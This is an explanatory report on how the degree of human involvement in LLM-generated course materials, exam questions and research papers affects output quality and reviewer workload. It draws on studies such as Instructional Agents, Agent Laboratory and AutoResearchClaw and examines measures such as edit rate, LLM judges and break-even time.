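# How the degree of human involvement in LLM-generated content changes output quality and reviewer workload

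## Degrees of human involvement, and how quality and effort are measured

Large language models (LLMs) generate text, including program code, in response to a written request. People can use the output as it stands, but often someone writes instructions beforehand, approves an outline halfway through, or corrects the finished draft. This involvement takes time and does not always improve the result. Researchers have compared these arrangements in universities, hospitals, software teams and offices, but they use different names for the same arrangement, and one study's measures of quality and effort often do not convert into another's.

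### From autonomous generation to unaided work

For example, an official might have to write a two-page memo for a town council on whether to open the public library on Sundays. The memo would need attendance figures, a staffing cost and a recommendation, and would take the official about two hours to write alone.

In *autonomous generation*, the official types one request and the model produces the whole memo without further input. In *guided generation*, the official supplies some direction, such as last year's memo as a template, a budget ceiling or one round of comments, and the model does the rest. *Co-pilot mode* adds several fixed checkpoints where a person must look at the work so far. The system might stop after the outline, the figures and the recommendation, each time waiting for the official to approve, redirect or comment. In *draft-and-edit*, the model writes a complete memo,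 and a person reviews and corrects it before the council sees it. At the far end of the range, the official writes the memo without a model.

The *reviewer* is whoever checks the memo, who may be the official or a colleague who never saw the request. *Reviewer workload* is all the time and effort spent reading, checking, correcting and redoing the output. *Correction effort* is the part spent changing the text.

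Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and answers its questions about preferences. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission, and an observer can only watch it or switch it off. Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request the same in all five versions of their example to show that autonomy is a design choice, separate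 from how capable the system is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes the same distinction for automated science, where a moderately autonomous system may make an important discovery and a fully autonomous one may produce trivial or wrong work.

The term "co-pilot" has two different meanings in these papers. Feng and colleagues use "copilot" for the operator role, where the person does most of the work. *Instructional Agents* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which generated university course materials under four levels of human involvement, uses "Full Co-Pilot" for a system that does the work itself and pauses after each subtask for feedback. This report uses "co-pilot mode" in the second sense.

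### What "more involvement" can mean

The arrangements above differ in at least three separate ways, so they don't form a single scale from less to more involvement. For example, an official who edits a finished draft for an hour has put in more work than one who clicks "approve" at three checkpoints.

One measure of human involvement is how often a person steps in. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. These users supervise less than beginners if we count approvals, but more if we count interruptions.

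The stage at which people get involved also matters. Objecting to a memo's outline wastes a minute of the model's work, while the same objection to the finished memo means starting again. Involvement can also be heavy at one stage and light at another. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model with the help of AI, rates the autonomy of each task on a five-level scale. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4, where the AI plans and carries out the work within human objectives. The design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2, where people specify the procedure, so an average of the levels would not describe any of these tasks.

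The official could approve the memo at every checkpoint and still let the model choose what it argues. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) comes closer to measuring who is in control. It sorts conversations with a five-step Human Agency Scale, from the AI handling a task alone to continuous human involvement. But the scale defines its middle step, equal partnership, partly by the person and the AI "outperforming either alone". Researchers therefore cannot use it to test whether equal partnership improves quality, because a partnership that failed to do so would not fit the definition.

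### Measuring quality

The usual standard is blinded expert rating, in which people who know the field compare several versions without knowing who or what produced each. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of models on real work tasks from 44 occupations, professionals ranked unlabeled documents and files. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

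A ranking also doesn't show whether the losing version was usable. When additional experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

A rubric, a fixed list of criteria that raters score one by one, gives more detail and makes raters look at the same things. But it doesn't measure anything outside the list, and an average over the criteria can hide a serious fault. The library memo, for example, could earn full marks for structure, clarity and tone even if its staffing cost were wrong by half.

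Acceptance, the share of outputs that people approve or use, is easy to collect but can be distorted by *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it carefully enough to notice errors. Feng and colleagues raise a similar concern about the approver role, in which a disengaged user may start "rubber stamping". A high acceptance rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the drafts were good or the reviewers were inattentive.

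Error counts can measure quality if someone other than the reviewer does the counting. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes an independent audit of the final documents, both assisted and unaided, by auditors who do not know which is which. It defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back. Auditors also miss defects. If they miss the same share in both groups, the measured difference shrinks toward zero, but if they are better at spotting some kinds of defect than others, the audit can show a difference that does not exist. A plain count also gives a misspelled street name the same weight as a wrong budget figure.

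Because expert time is expensive, many studies use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the output in place of a person. When choosing the better of two documents, the automated grader in GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the experts' 71% agreement with one another. Agreement can be much worse when the judge scores a single document. Yao and colleagues found that their LLM judges mostly gave scores between 2.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale, while experienced instructors used far more of the scale. The judges could also get the order wrong. Instructors gave GPT-4o's learning objectives an average of 4.24 and its syllabi 2.74, but GPT-4o, judging its own work, scored the syllabi higher, at 3.12 compared with 2.63 for the objectives.

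### Measuring effort

Reviewers' work can be timed, but it is hard to decide when to stop the clock. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 more minutes, but someone will have to deal with the two wrong figures later, and that time isn't recorded. Asking people how long they took is worse than timing them. Lijo notes that software developers in a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

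*Edit rate* is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected text. If a reviewer makes 40 one-word changes to a memo that ends up 800 words long, the edit rate is 5%. The measure comes from machine translation, where correcting a machine's output by hand is called post-editing. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, counted the fewest edits needed to turn a system's output into an existing reference translation. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a run of words of any length. In their example, four edits against a 13-word reference give an edit rate of 31%, even though the machine's sentence was fluent and lacked only the word "American".

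That seemed harsh, so Snover and colleagues added a human-targeted version. A fluent speaker edits the machine's output until it reads well and has the right meaning, and the measure counts the edits needed to reach that text. The average edit rate fell from 49.6% to 33.5%. They still divided by the length of the original references, because annotators could otherwise have lowered the score by writing long corrections. Later users often interpret the rate more simply. *Aya Dataset* (2024), which describes a multilingual collection of training examples, treats it as the share of words in the final text that an editor had to change, which is the sense used here. The share of drafts that people edit is a poor substitute for this rate. In the Aya data, editors changed similar shares of the Russian and French texts (86.5% and 84.5%), but the edit rates were 37.4% for Russian and 5.6% for French.

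Edit rate leaves out the time a reviewer spends finding what to edit. Correcting one wrong staffing figure in the 800-word library memo is a single edit, or about 0.1%, but it might take twenty minutes of checking payroll records and might reverse the recommendation. Rewording a clumsy paragraph could produce sixty edits in three minutes. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) therefore separates perceived effort, editing time per word and edit rate, and treats edit rate as an indirect sign of effort.

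Edit rate also depends partly on who is editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), the edit rates of language-technology experts and translators differed by more than 10 points, possibly because the translators were used to post-editing guidelines and followed them. Automatic quality scores can't replace measurements of the editing itself. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of post-editing across several languages, found that these scores tracked editing effort poorly.

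Software can log the number of interventions automatically, but one click on "approve" and forty minutes of rewriting each count as one. The remaining option is to ask experts how much revision a document needs. On the scale that Yao and colleagues used, 5 means minimal edits, 3 means moderate revisions in structure or clarity, and 1 means complete redevelopment. This is quick and captures problems that edit rate misses, but the experts are predicting the effort without having done the revising. Yao and colleagues also use this score to measure quality. Because a higher score means both better quality and less revision, it cannot reveal cases where one changes without the other.

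### The break-even rule

When does draft-and-edit save time at all? Suppose that briefing the model takes *g* minutes, reviewing its draft takes *r*, and writing the document from scratch takes *S*. A share *p* of the drafts is usable. The official pays for briefing and review every time, and in the remaining 1 − *p* of cases throws the draft away and writes the memo after all. The expected time is therefore

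*g* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*S*.

This is less than *S* only if *p* is greater than (*g* + *r*)/*S*.

With invented numbers for the library memo, let *S* be 120 minutes, *g* 5, *r* 25 and *p* 0.6. The expected time is 5 + 25 + 0.4 × 120 = 78 minutes, which is 42 minutes less than unaided work. The break-even point is 30/120, so using the model saves time on average if more than a quarter of its drafts are usable. Even if every draft were perfect, the official would still spend 30 minutes on each memo, so a better model couldn't make the work more than four times as fast unless briefing or review also became quicker.

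Patwardhan and colleagues use a formula of the same form. In their tasks an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 to review a model's attempt, which puts break-even at roughly 27 or 28%. They counted a draft as usable only if graders preferred it to the human's version. GPT-4o managed that 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the expert down. For o4-mini, at 29.1%, the gain was 2%, and for GPT-5, at 39%, it was 12%. Those models are now old, but the contrast with the raw speed is still instructive: GPT-5 produced its drafts 90 times as fast as the experts worked. (The 404 minutes came from experts' own reports, which other experts validated, while software recorded the 109.)

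All of this assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft. If the reviewer of the library memo catches only 70% of them, the official rewrites 28% of the memos instead of 40%, and the expected time falls to 5 + 25 + 0.28 × 120 = 63.6 minutes. But 12% of all memos then go to the council with something seriously wrong in them, so measuring time alone would make a careless reviewer look more efficient.

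Checking for longer catches more errors, with diminishing returns. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a worker who hands tasks to an AI, assumes this pattern. In a common form of its detection curve, each equal period of checking catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. If 25 minutes of checking catches 70% of the bad drafts, another 25 minutes catches 70% of the rest, for a total of 91%.

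| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Minutes per memo | Bad memos sent |
|---|---|---|
| Official writes alone | 120 | 0% (assumed) |
| 25-minute review, catches everything | 78 | 0% |
| 25-minute review, catches 70% | 63.6 | 12% |
| 50-minute review, catches 91% | 98.7 | 3.6% |
| No review | 5 | 40% |

The best row depends on how long a bad memo takes to fix once it has gone out. Compared with the 25-minute review that catches 70%, the 50-minute review adds about 35 minutes per memo and stops another 8.4 bad memos in every hundred from going out. It is therefore worth doing if each of those would take more than about 418 minutes to fix. Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and recommends that studies publish it so that readers can compare it with their own defect costs.

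Lijo also tested how misplaced trust affects checking, using an AI model as the reviewer. Of the drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. The test used one AI reviewer whose instructions specified the costs of checking and of errors, so it isn't evidence about how people behave, but it does show the mechanism in the table, where less checking takes less time and lets more errors through.

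The calculation leaves out false alarms and repairs, both of which are common in practice. If the official wrongly rejected one usable draft in ten, that would add 7.2 minutes to each memo without improving it. People also repair drafts more often than they discard them. If repairs took no time, the 78 minutes would drop to 30, so with a reviewer who catches everything, the true figure lies between 30 and 78 minutes. Lijo applies the same reasoning to the GPT-5 result and gets a speedup of between 1.12 and 3.56 times, which is a wide range to base a purchasing decision on.

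### Why a study needs three arms

To learn what human involvement contributes, a study needs one arm (a group of tasks or people treated in the same way) in which people work alone, one in which the model works alone, and one that combines them. A hospital trial in Kyoto, for instance, compared doctors' own documents with unedited and edited model drafts.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that blinded raters score the official's own memos 70 out of 100, the model's memos 80, and the model's memos edited by the official 75. A study without the model-only arm would correctly report that AI assistance raised quality by five points, but readers would probably assume that the official's editing had helped, when it lowered the score by five points. A study without the human-only arm would show that editing lowered quality, but not that the edited memos were still better than those the official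 wrote alone.

Human involvement could plausibly lower or raise output quality. Feng and colleagues point out that when material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, however, a worker who is better at the task than the AI can lower the chance of success by delegating the task and not checking the result.

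The human-only arm also gives the measures a baseline. Editors change people's writing too, so a 10% edit rate on the model's memos is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same reviewer would change a colleague's. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) provides this baseline for translation by measuring edits to both professional translators' work and machine output. Patwardhan and colleagues, by contrast, count the time spent reviewing the model's work but not the time normally spent reviewing the human expert's, which biases their comparison against the model.

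A study needs at least three arms. A single arm combining human and LLM work tests only one arrangement. If it differs from the other arms in the frequency, stage and direction of human involvement at once, researchers can't tell which difference produced the result. Separating their effects requires several combined arms that differ in one respect at a time.

Even then, the result is an average. When each task is assigned to only one arm, researchers can't observe how it would have gone in another. In METR's study of 246 programming tasks, developers took 19% longer on average with AI. Lijo reanalyzed the data and found them consistent with AI having sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

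## University course materials made under four levels of human involvement

Yao and colleagues at Arizona State University tested Instructional Agents, a system that writes the learning objectives, syllabus, assessments, slides and lecturer's script for a whole university course. They ran it on the same five courses under four arrangements, which differed in what a person contributed and when. Several arrangements combined human and LLM work, but some of these differed from one another in more than one respect.

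### How the system works and what the person does

Instructional Agents uses copies of one language model, each instructed to play a different member of a university department. The Teaching Faculty agent proposes the content and takes part throughout. The Instructional Designer agent organizes the content, the Teaching Assistant agent produces the formatted slides, the Course Coordinator agent supplies background on the students, and the Program Chair agent reviews the result. Another agent plays a student and comments on anything unclear.

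The work has three phases with three subtasks each. The agents first set objectives, describe the likely students and list the available resources. They then plan the syllabus, slides and assessments. Finally, they write the materials, review them and test them on the simulated student. To make slides, for example, the Instructional Designer agent writes an outline, the Teaching Faculty agent adds explanations and examples, and the Teaching Assistant agent converts everything into LaTeX, a typesetting language.

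Despite the job titles, all of these are software. What the human lecturer does depends on the mode.

In Autonomous Mode, the lecturer types the name or topic of the course and does nothing more until the materials are finished.

In Catalog-Guided Mode, the lecturer also supplies a catalogue at the start. The sample catalogue covers the students, the instructor's preferences, the course structure, assessment, teaching constraints, institutional requirements and feedback from earlier years. In this sample, the students know Python but have some gaps in mathematics, and the course is limited to about 50 slides.

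In Feedback-Guided Mode, the lecturer reads the agents' draft and writes suggestions, and the system reruns the relevant step with those suggestions added to the original request. For instance, the lecturer can have the assessment plan redone without regenerating the whole course. This mode and the catalogue mode are both forms of guided generation.

Full Co-Pilot Mode combines the catalogue with a checkpoint after every subtask, so a lecturer could approve, correct or redirect the work nine times in one course. Even in this mode, the lecturer mostly can't edit sentences directly. Feedback mainly makes the system regenerate the material, which Yao and colleagues list as a limitation. Agent Laboratory, a system that writes research papers, has a similar mode.

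### What the added minutes bought

All five courses were in computing, from data mining to reinforcement learning. For each course, Yao and colleagues recruited five raters, a mix of faculty and senior PhD students who had taught before. The raters scored the five kinds of material and the whole package on the five-point revision scale described earlier, where a higher score means less revision. Every agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

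The table averages the scores over the five courses and uses the midpoint of each time range to work out the gain per minute.

| Mode | Average score | Gain over autonomous | Human minutes | Gain per human minute | Computing hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 3.01 | – | 0 | – | 2.2 |
| Catalog-Guided | 3.52 | 0.51 | 10–15 | 0.041 | 3.7 |
| Feedback-Guided | 3.45 | 0.45 | 20–30 | 0.018 | 2.5 |
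| Full Co-Pilot | 3.74 | 0.73 | 30–45 | 0.020 | 4.7 |

The catalogue alone produced 70% of the co-pilot gain with about a third of the human time. Full co-pilot mode added another 0.22 points but took about 25 more minutes. That is 0.009 points per minute, less than a quarter of the catalogue's rate. Computing costs hardly matter, at 22 to 36 cents per course.

The catalogue, a form filled in beforehand, probably did better than feedback on the finished draft partly because it contains facts the model can't guess, such as a department's grading policy. Feedback did better only on slides (3.32 against 3.20) and scripts (3.58 against 3.46), where a reader can see what is wrong on the page. The two kinds of input also seem to overlap, since co-pilot mode, which combines them, gained 0.73 points rather than the 0.96 their separate gains add up to. But feedback in co-pilot mode also came at different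 moments, so overlap may not be the only reason for the difference.

The catalogue's 10 to 15 minutes of human time may be an underestimate. Yao and colleagues define human time as time spent on review or co-pilot interaction, which may not include compiling the catalogue. A lecturer with last year's syllabus and student evaluations might fill it in quickly, but someone teaching a new course would need longer.

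Despite its low gain per minute, co-pilot mode is worth the extra 25 minutes if the extra 0.22 points save more than 25 minutes of revision later. Suppose, hypothetically, that revising a course takes ten hours at a score of 3 and five hours at a score of 4. Then 0.22 points would save the lecturer 66 minutes of revision. A net saving seems plausible for a whole semester of slides, but nobody measured how much revision time a point saves.

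### Whether co-pilot mode was always best

Co-pilot mode had the highest average in every course, leading the next-best mode by between 0.10 and 0.35 points. Yao and colleagues describe it as consistently the best, which is true of these averages but not of every type of material within a course. Of the 30 combinations of course and material, co-pilot mode came first alone in 21, tied for first in five and lost in four.

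| Course | Material | Co-pilot score | Best score in another mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slide scripts | 4.07 | 4.13 (feedback) |
| 2 | Whole package | 3.80 | 3.87 (feedback) |
| 4 | Slides | 3.33 | 3.42 (catalogue) |
| 5 | Slides | 3.33 | 3.42 (feedback) |
| 3 | Learning objectives | 4.17 | 4.17 (catalogue) |
| 3 | Whole package | 3.50 | 3.50 (catalogue) |
| 4 | Learning objectives | 3.75 | 3.75 (catalogue) |
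| 4 | Assessments | 3.31 | 3.31 (catalogue) |
| 5 | Syllabus | 3.56 | 3.56 (feedback) |

The four losses are by only 0.06 to 0.09 points. Each score is an average of 12 or 15 ratings, so one rater giving one criterion one more point would produce a gap of about that size. But five of the 21 wins are just as narrow.

The number of raters is also doubtful. Yao and colleagues report five per course, which would give 15 ratings for a material with three criteria. The autonomous learning objectives in course 3 scored 3.42, which cannot be the average of 15 whole-number ratings but can be the average of 12 (41 divided by 12). The same arithmetic holds throughout courses 3, 4 and 5, so each probably had four raters.

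The written summary of the results doesn't quite match the scores either. According to the summary, co-pilot mode helped most with learning objectives, slide scripts and the whole package. The package did gain the most over autonomous mode (1.01 points), but scripts gained the least (0.43) and objectives the second least (0.58).

### The person's contribution and the system's

Yao and colleagues also tested how much the role-playing improved the score. A single agent using the same model averaged 2.33. Dividing the work among the full set of agents raised the average to 3.01, a gain of 0.68, without any human time. Co-pilot mode added a further 0.73, so the system's design improved the score about as much as human involvement did.

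The extra agents mostly improved the slides, whose score rose from 1.23, close to unusable, to 2.79, while the score for learning objectives rose only from 3.48 to 3.55. Human input helped most with the package as a whole and with the syllabus, which gained 0.87 points.

Some of the results from removing one agent at a time are hard to believe. Without the Teaching Assistant agent, the average fell slightly to 2.91, but the score for the whole package rose from 2.78 to 3.86, higher than co-pilot mode's 3.79. Without the Teaching Faculty agent, the score for scripts rose from 3.27 to 3.83. These agents may have made the materials worse, but noisy ratings are a simpler explanation, and noise would affect the comparison of modes too. In a separate comparison of three models, materials from gpt-4o-mini averaged 3.54. If that comparison used autonomous mode, a new round of rating changed the score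 by as much as the catalogue did.

Yao and colleagues used human ratings to compare the modes because LLM judges gave nearly uniform scores. For the course packages that GPT-4o generated, instructors' average ratings ranged from 3.45 to 4.64 across the five courses, while GPT-4o's own scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03.

### Did the workload fall?

The paper's full title includes the phrase "Reducing Teaching Faculty Workload", but the experiment didn't measure workload. The revision scores are only predictions, and nobody made a course without AI, so there is no human-only time to compare with the 30 to 45 minutes. There is no quality score for human-only materials either, and a lecturer's own slides might also get a 3.7 from colleagues. The direct evidence on workload is informal comments from five reviewers, one of whom mentioned saving "substantial planning time".

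In the ratings, experienced teachers expected to revise gpt-4o-mini's materials less when a person had given the model some direction. Most of that improvement came from information supplied at the start. Newer models are much stronger and would probably need fewer corrections. They would still need the department's policies, so the benefit of supplying a catalogue may outlast the benefit of feedback.

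### Studies that timed the work

Other researchers have measured how long it takes to produce lessons, exam questions and feedback. Their estimates of the time saved vary widely, partly because they start and stop timing at different points. An early comparison, *ChatGPT versus human in generating medical graduate exam multiple choice questions*, counted only the model's response time and excluded even the time the operator spent copying and pasting.

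In *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, a pilot with 20 student quizzes, the model wrote feedback about 15 times as fast as faculty could mark by hand. Faculty then spent 56 minutes reviewing and amending it, which brought the total to about 67 minutes. Marking by hand would have taken an estimated 2.8 hours, so the whole process was about 2.5 times as fast. Eight of the 20 files needed changes, four of them major, typically because the feedback had left out critical adverse drug reactions or contraindications.

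The most detailed time log comes from a Hong Kong licensing exam in emergency medicine. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 questions from GPT-4o with 100 from a panel of 26 specialists. Six other specialists reviewed both sets. They pasted their comments on the AI questions into ChatGPT for revision, much as in Feedback-Guided Mode. The AI questions took 24.5 person-hours and the specialists' questions took 96.

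Nearly all of that saving came from writing, which fell from 71 hours to 2. Review took 15 hours instead of 17, and corrections took 4 instead of 5. Even if the model had written its questions instantly, 22.5 hours of work would have remained. The reviewers judged 14 of the AI questions to be at the wrong level of difficulty, compared with one of the specialists' questions, and six to be irrelevant to emergency medicine, compared with none. The specialists made 24 grammar or spelling errors, while the model made none. The reviewers knew which questions the model had written, and that may have influenced their judgments.

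*ConnectED* (2026), which describes a Vietnamese lesson-planning system, reports the largest time savings for school lessons. Preparing a 45-minute lesson took three to four hours by hand, 1 to 1.5 hours with a general-purpose LLM and 15 to 20 minutes with ConnectED. Most of the time with ConnectED was spent reviewing and approving. The system uses templates aligned with the national curriculum, so the time it saves over a general-purpose LLM resembles the gain from a catalogue. In addition, 94% of teachers said they would use the system again, which measures acceptance but doesn't show that the lessons were as good.

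Randomized trials found much smaller savings. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) studied 259 science teachers in 68 English schools for ten weeks. According to the project page of the same title from the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that funded the trial, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 minutes for those without AI. A panel that didn't know which group had produced which materials saw no difference in quality. This is one of the few studies here with a proper human-only arm, although it had no model-only arm.

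A second trial tested Aila, a lesson assistant that drafts a plan for the teacher to refine, with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that the Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on planning, compared with three hours and 19 minutes for the comparison group. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial may understate how much time AI saves overall.

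Both trials measured the effect of offering teachers a tool, not how fast the tool makes one lesson. Only 81% of the Aila group used it at all, and use declined over the ten weeks. Teachers also reported their own hours, in weekly diaries. Still, these trials are among the best evidence available. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers.

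Time saved on planning doesn't necessarily shorten the working week. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a survey in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours, and one in ten said it had added work.

Small tasks can also take a lot of time when repeated. Teachers in *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) needed about four minutes with an LLM to adapt one mathematics problem to students' interests. At that rate, adapting a problem for each of 25 students would take 100 minutes, which few teachers could spend on a single exercise.

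### What editing leaves behind

The share of exam questions that pass review depends heavily on the standard reviewers apply. In *Generation of Kazakhstan's unified national testing variants using AI*, experts accepted 50.5% of 200 generated items unchanged and another 47% after corrections. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, reviewers accepted 41.5% of 260 questions unchanged, edited 33.1% and rejected the rest.

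Question selection was much stricter for a Swiss specialty exam in gynecology and obstetrics. In *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o draft 90 questions. Screening left 45, and a review board that didn't know their origin approved 23. The board also approved 15 of 25 questions drafted by experts. Someone therefore had to read about four AI drafts for each approved question, compared with 1.7 expert drafts.

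Twelve of the approved AI questions went into the real exam, which 304 candidates took. On average, candidates answered 84.7% of them correctly, compared with 73.5% of the new expert questions. A good multiple-choice question needs wrong answers that tempt people, but in six of the 11 AI questions with a single best answer, every wrong option attracted fewer than 5% of the specialist candidates. The same was true of two of the 11 comparable expert questions. The reviewers had removed errors but left many questions too easy. The exam committee's choice of questions may have contributed to this, and with only 12 AI questions the averages are uncertain.

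*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study in Singapore, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. It compared 30 of the model's questions, each edited in one structured round, with 30 that educators had written. The AI-assisted questions were no longer too easy, and the 73 doctors who took both sets scored lower on them (19.1 out of 30, against 21.1). The doctors rated the two sets as equally clear and relevant. The AI-assisted questions were on average worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Stronger candidates tended to do worse on six of the AI-assisted questions and three of the educators' questions.

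A less reliable set of questions has to be longer, which adds to the workload. Sze and colleagues estimate that a test would need 116 of the AI-assisted questions to reach a conventional reliability threshold, or 48 of the educators' questions. In the Hong Kong log, AI questions took an average of about 15 minutes each and human ones about 58. At those rates, the AI-assisted test would take 28 hours to make and the educators' test 46, or about 1.6 times as long, even though each human question took nearly four times as long. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from two different exams and two different models.

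## Research papers written by AI systems with different schedules of human intervention

Some AI systems can run computer experiments to answer a research question and write up the results as a paper. A badly designed experiment ruins the results and the paper, however well the model writes, so the stage at which people step in may matter more than it did for course materials. Researchers have compared papers with anywhere from zero to 23 points of human input, mostly in machine learning, where a program can carry out the whole experiment.

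### Agent Laboratory's checkpoints

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides research among AI agents with job titles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer. The work has seven subtasks: finding earlier papers, planning, preparing data, running experiments, interpreting the results, writing the report and refining it. In autonomous mode, a person supplies only the research idea. In co-pilot mode, the system stops after every subtask, and the person either lets it continue or, as in Instructional Agents, makes it try again with notes, for example to add a missing paper.

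In the autonomous test, the system wrote a paper on each of five questions with each of three OpenAI models from 2024, for a total of 15 papers. One question was whether word order affects how language models answer multiple-choice questions. Ten PhD students each reviewed three papers, using the criteria of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers averaged 3.8 out of 10, compared with about 5.9 for papers that NeurIPS accepts.

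Each researcher then steered two papers in co-pilot mode, one on a topic of their own and the other on one of the five questions. Outside reviewers gave these papers an average score of 4.38, an improvement of 0.58 points but still about 1.5 points below a typical accepted paper.

Schmidgall and colleagues don't say how many researchers took part, but there were probably four. All 42 averages they report for the two groups of co-pilot papers are multiples of a quarter point, as they would be with four people, and the response rate to an optional question was 75%, or three out of four. If so, there were eight papers, and with one outside score for each, the whole gain comes to fewer than five points spread over eight reviews. One generous reviewer could account for a good part of it. The January 2025 abstract said that human involvement "significantly improves" quality, but they dropped "significantly"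 in the version published that November.

The choice of baseline also affects where the gain appears. All the co-pilot papers used o1-mini for nearly every subtask, but the published comparison is with the average of all three models. When the baseline is o1-mini's own autonomous papers instead, the gain in technical quality (scored out of 4) falls from 0.75 to 0.45, the gain in clarity rises from 0.23 to 0.53, and the overall gain stays the same. Significance and contribution hardly changed on either comparison, so the co-pilots made the papers sounder and easier to read without making the findings more important.

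### Why the co-pilots were harder to please

Co-pilots, the people who steered the system, rated its usefulness 3.75 out of 5, lower than the 4.3 given by PhD students who only read the papers o1-mini wrote autonomously. The gap was wider for experiment quality, which co-pilots rated 2.38 and the PhD students rated 3.2.

Schmidgall and colleagues conclude from the co-pilots' comments that the co-pilots had trouble getting the agents to carry out exactly what they had in mind. The co-pilots saw where the system departed from their plan, whereas the PhD students had no plan to compare the report with. The survey asked the students to imagine that they had given an assistant this question and received this report, so any competent report could look like a useful start.

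This explanation fits some of the scores better than others. Co-pilots rated the experiments lower on their own topics (2.25) than on the set questions (2.5), as one would expect from people who know exactly what they want. But they found the tool more useful on their own topics (4.0 versus 3.5), perhaps because they had a use for the results. They also rated their papers lower overall than outsiders did (4.13 versus 4.38).

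Users' satisfaction can fall while quality rises, because being involved gives them a standard to compare the output with. A survey of users alone would have suggested that co-pilot mode made the papers worse.

An LLM judge was misleading in the other direction. The automated reviewer gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1, above the usual level of accepted papers and 2.3 points above the human score. It also got the order of the models backwards:

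| Model | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| o1-mini | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| o1-preview | 4.0 | 5.9 |

These differences are small, so the exact reversal may be due to chance. Still, the same kind of reviewer had predicted acceptance decisions for 500 real conference papers about as well as people did, with 65% accuracy compared with 66%. One likely reason it did worse here is that Agent Laboratory uses such a reviewer to score drafts during revision, so the finished papers had already been revised several times to improve those scores.

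### Seven schedules in AutoResearchClaw

Agent Laboratory's co-pilots stepped in after every subtask, so the experiment couldn't show which checkpoints were worth having. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly. Its system divides a project into 23 stages, from defining the topic to verifying the citations. Three agents with different roles debate the hypotheses, and three more debate the results. When an experiment crashes, the system tries to repair the code or changes direction. It also logs every number the experiments produce, and at stage 17 it does not draft a paper if there are no usable results.

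Liu and colleagues ran ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of human input. Six stages matter most for the comparison: screening the literature (stage 5), generating hypotheses (8), designing the experiment (9), analyzing the results (14), drafting the paper (17) and a final quality check (20). In the table, a valid paper is one that the system completed, and an accepted paper is one that scored at least 5 out of 10, not one that a conference accepted.

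| Schedule | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Average score of valid papers | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Three checkpoints | 5, 9, 20 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Co-pilot | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
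| Early only | 5, 8, 9 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only | 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

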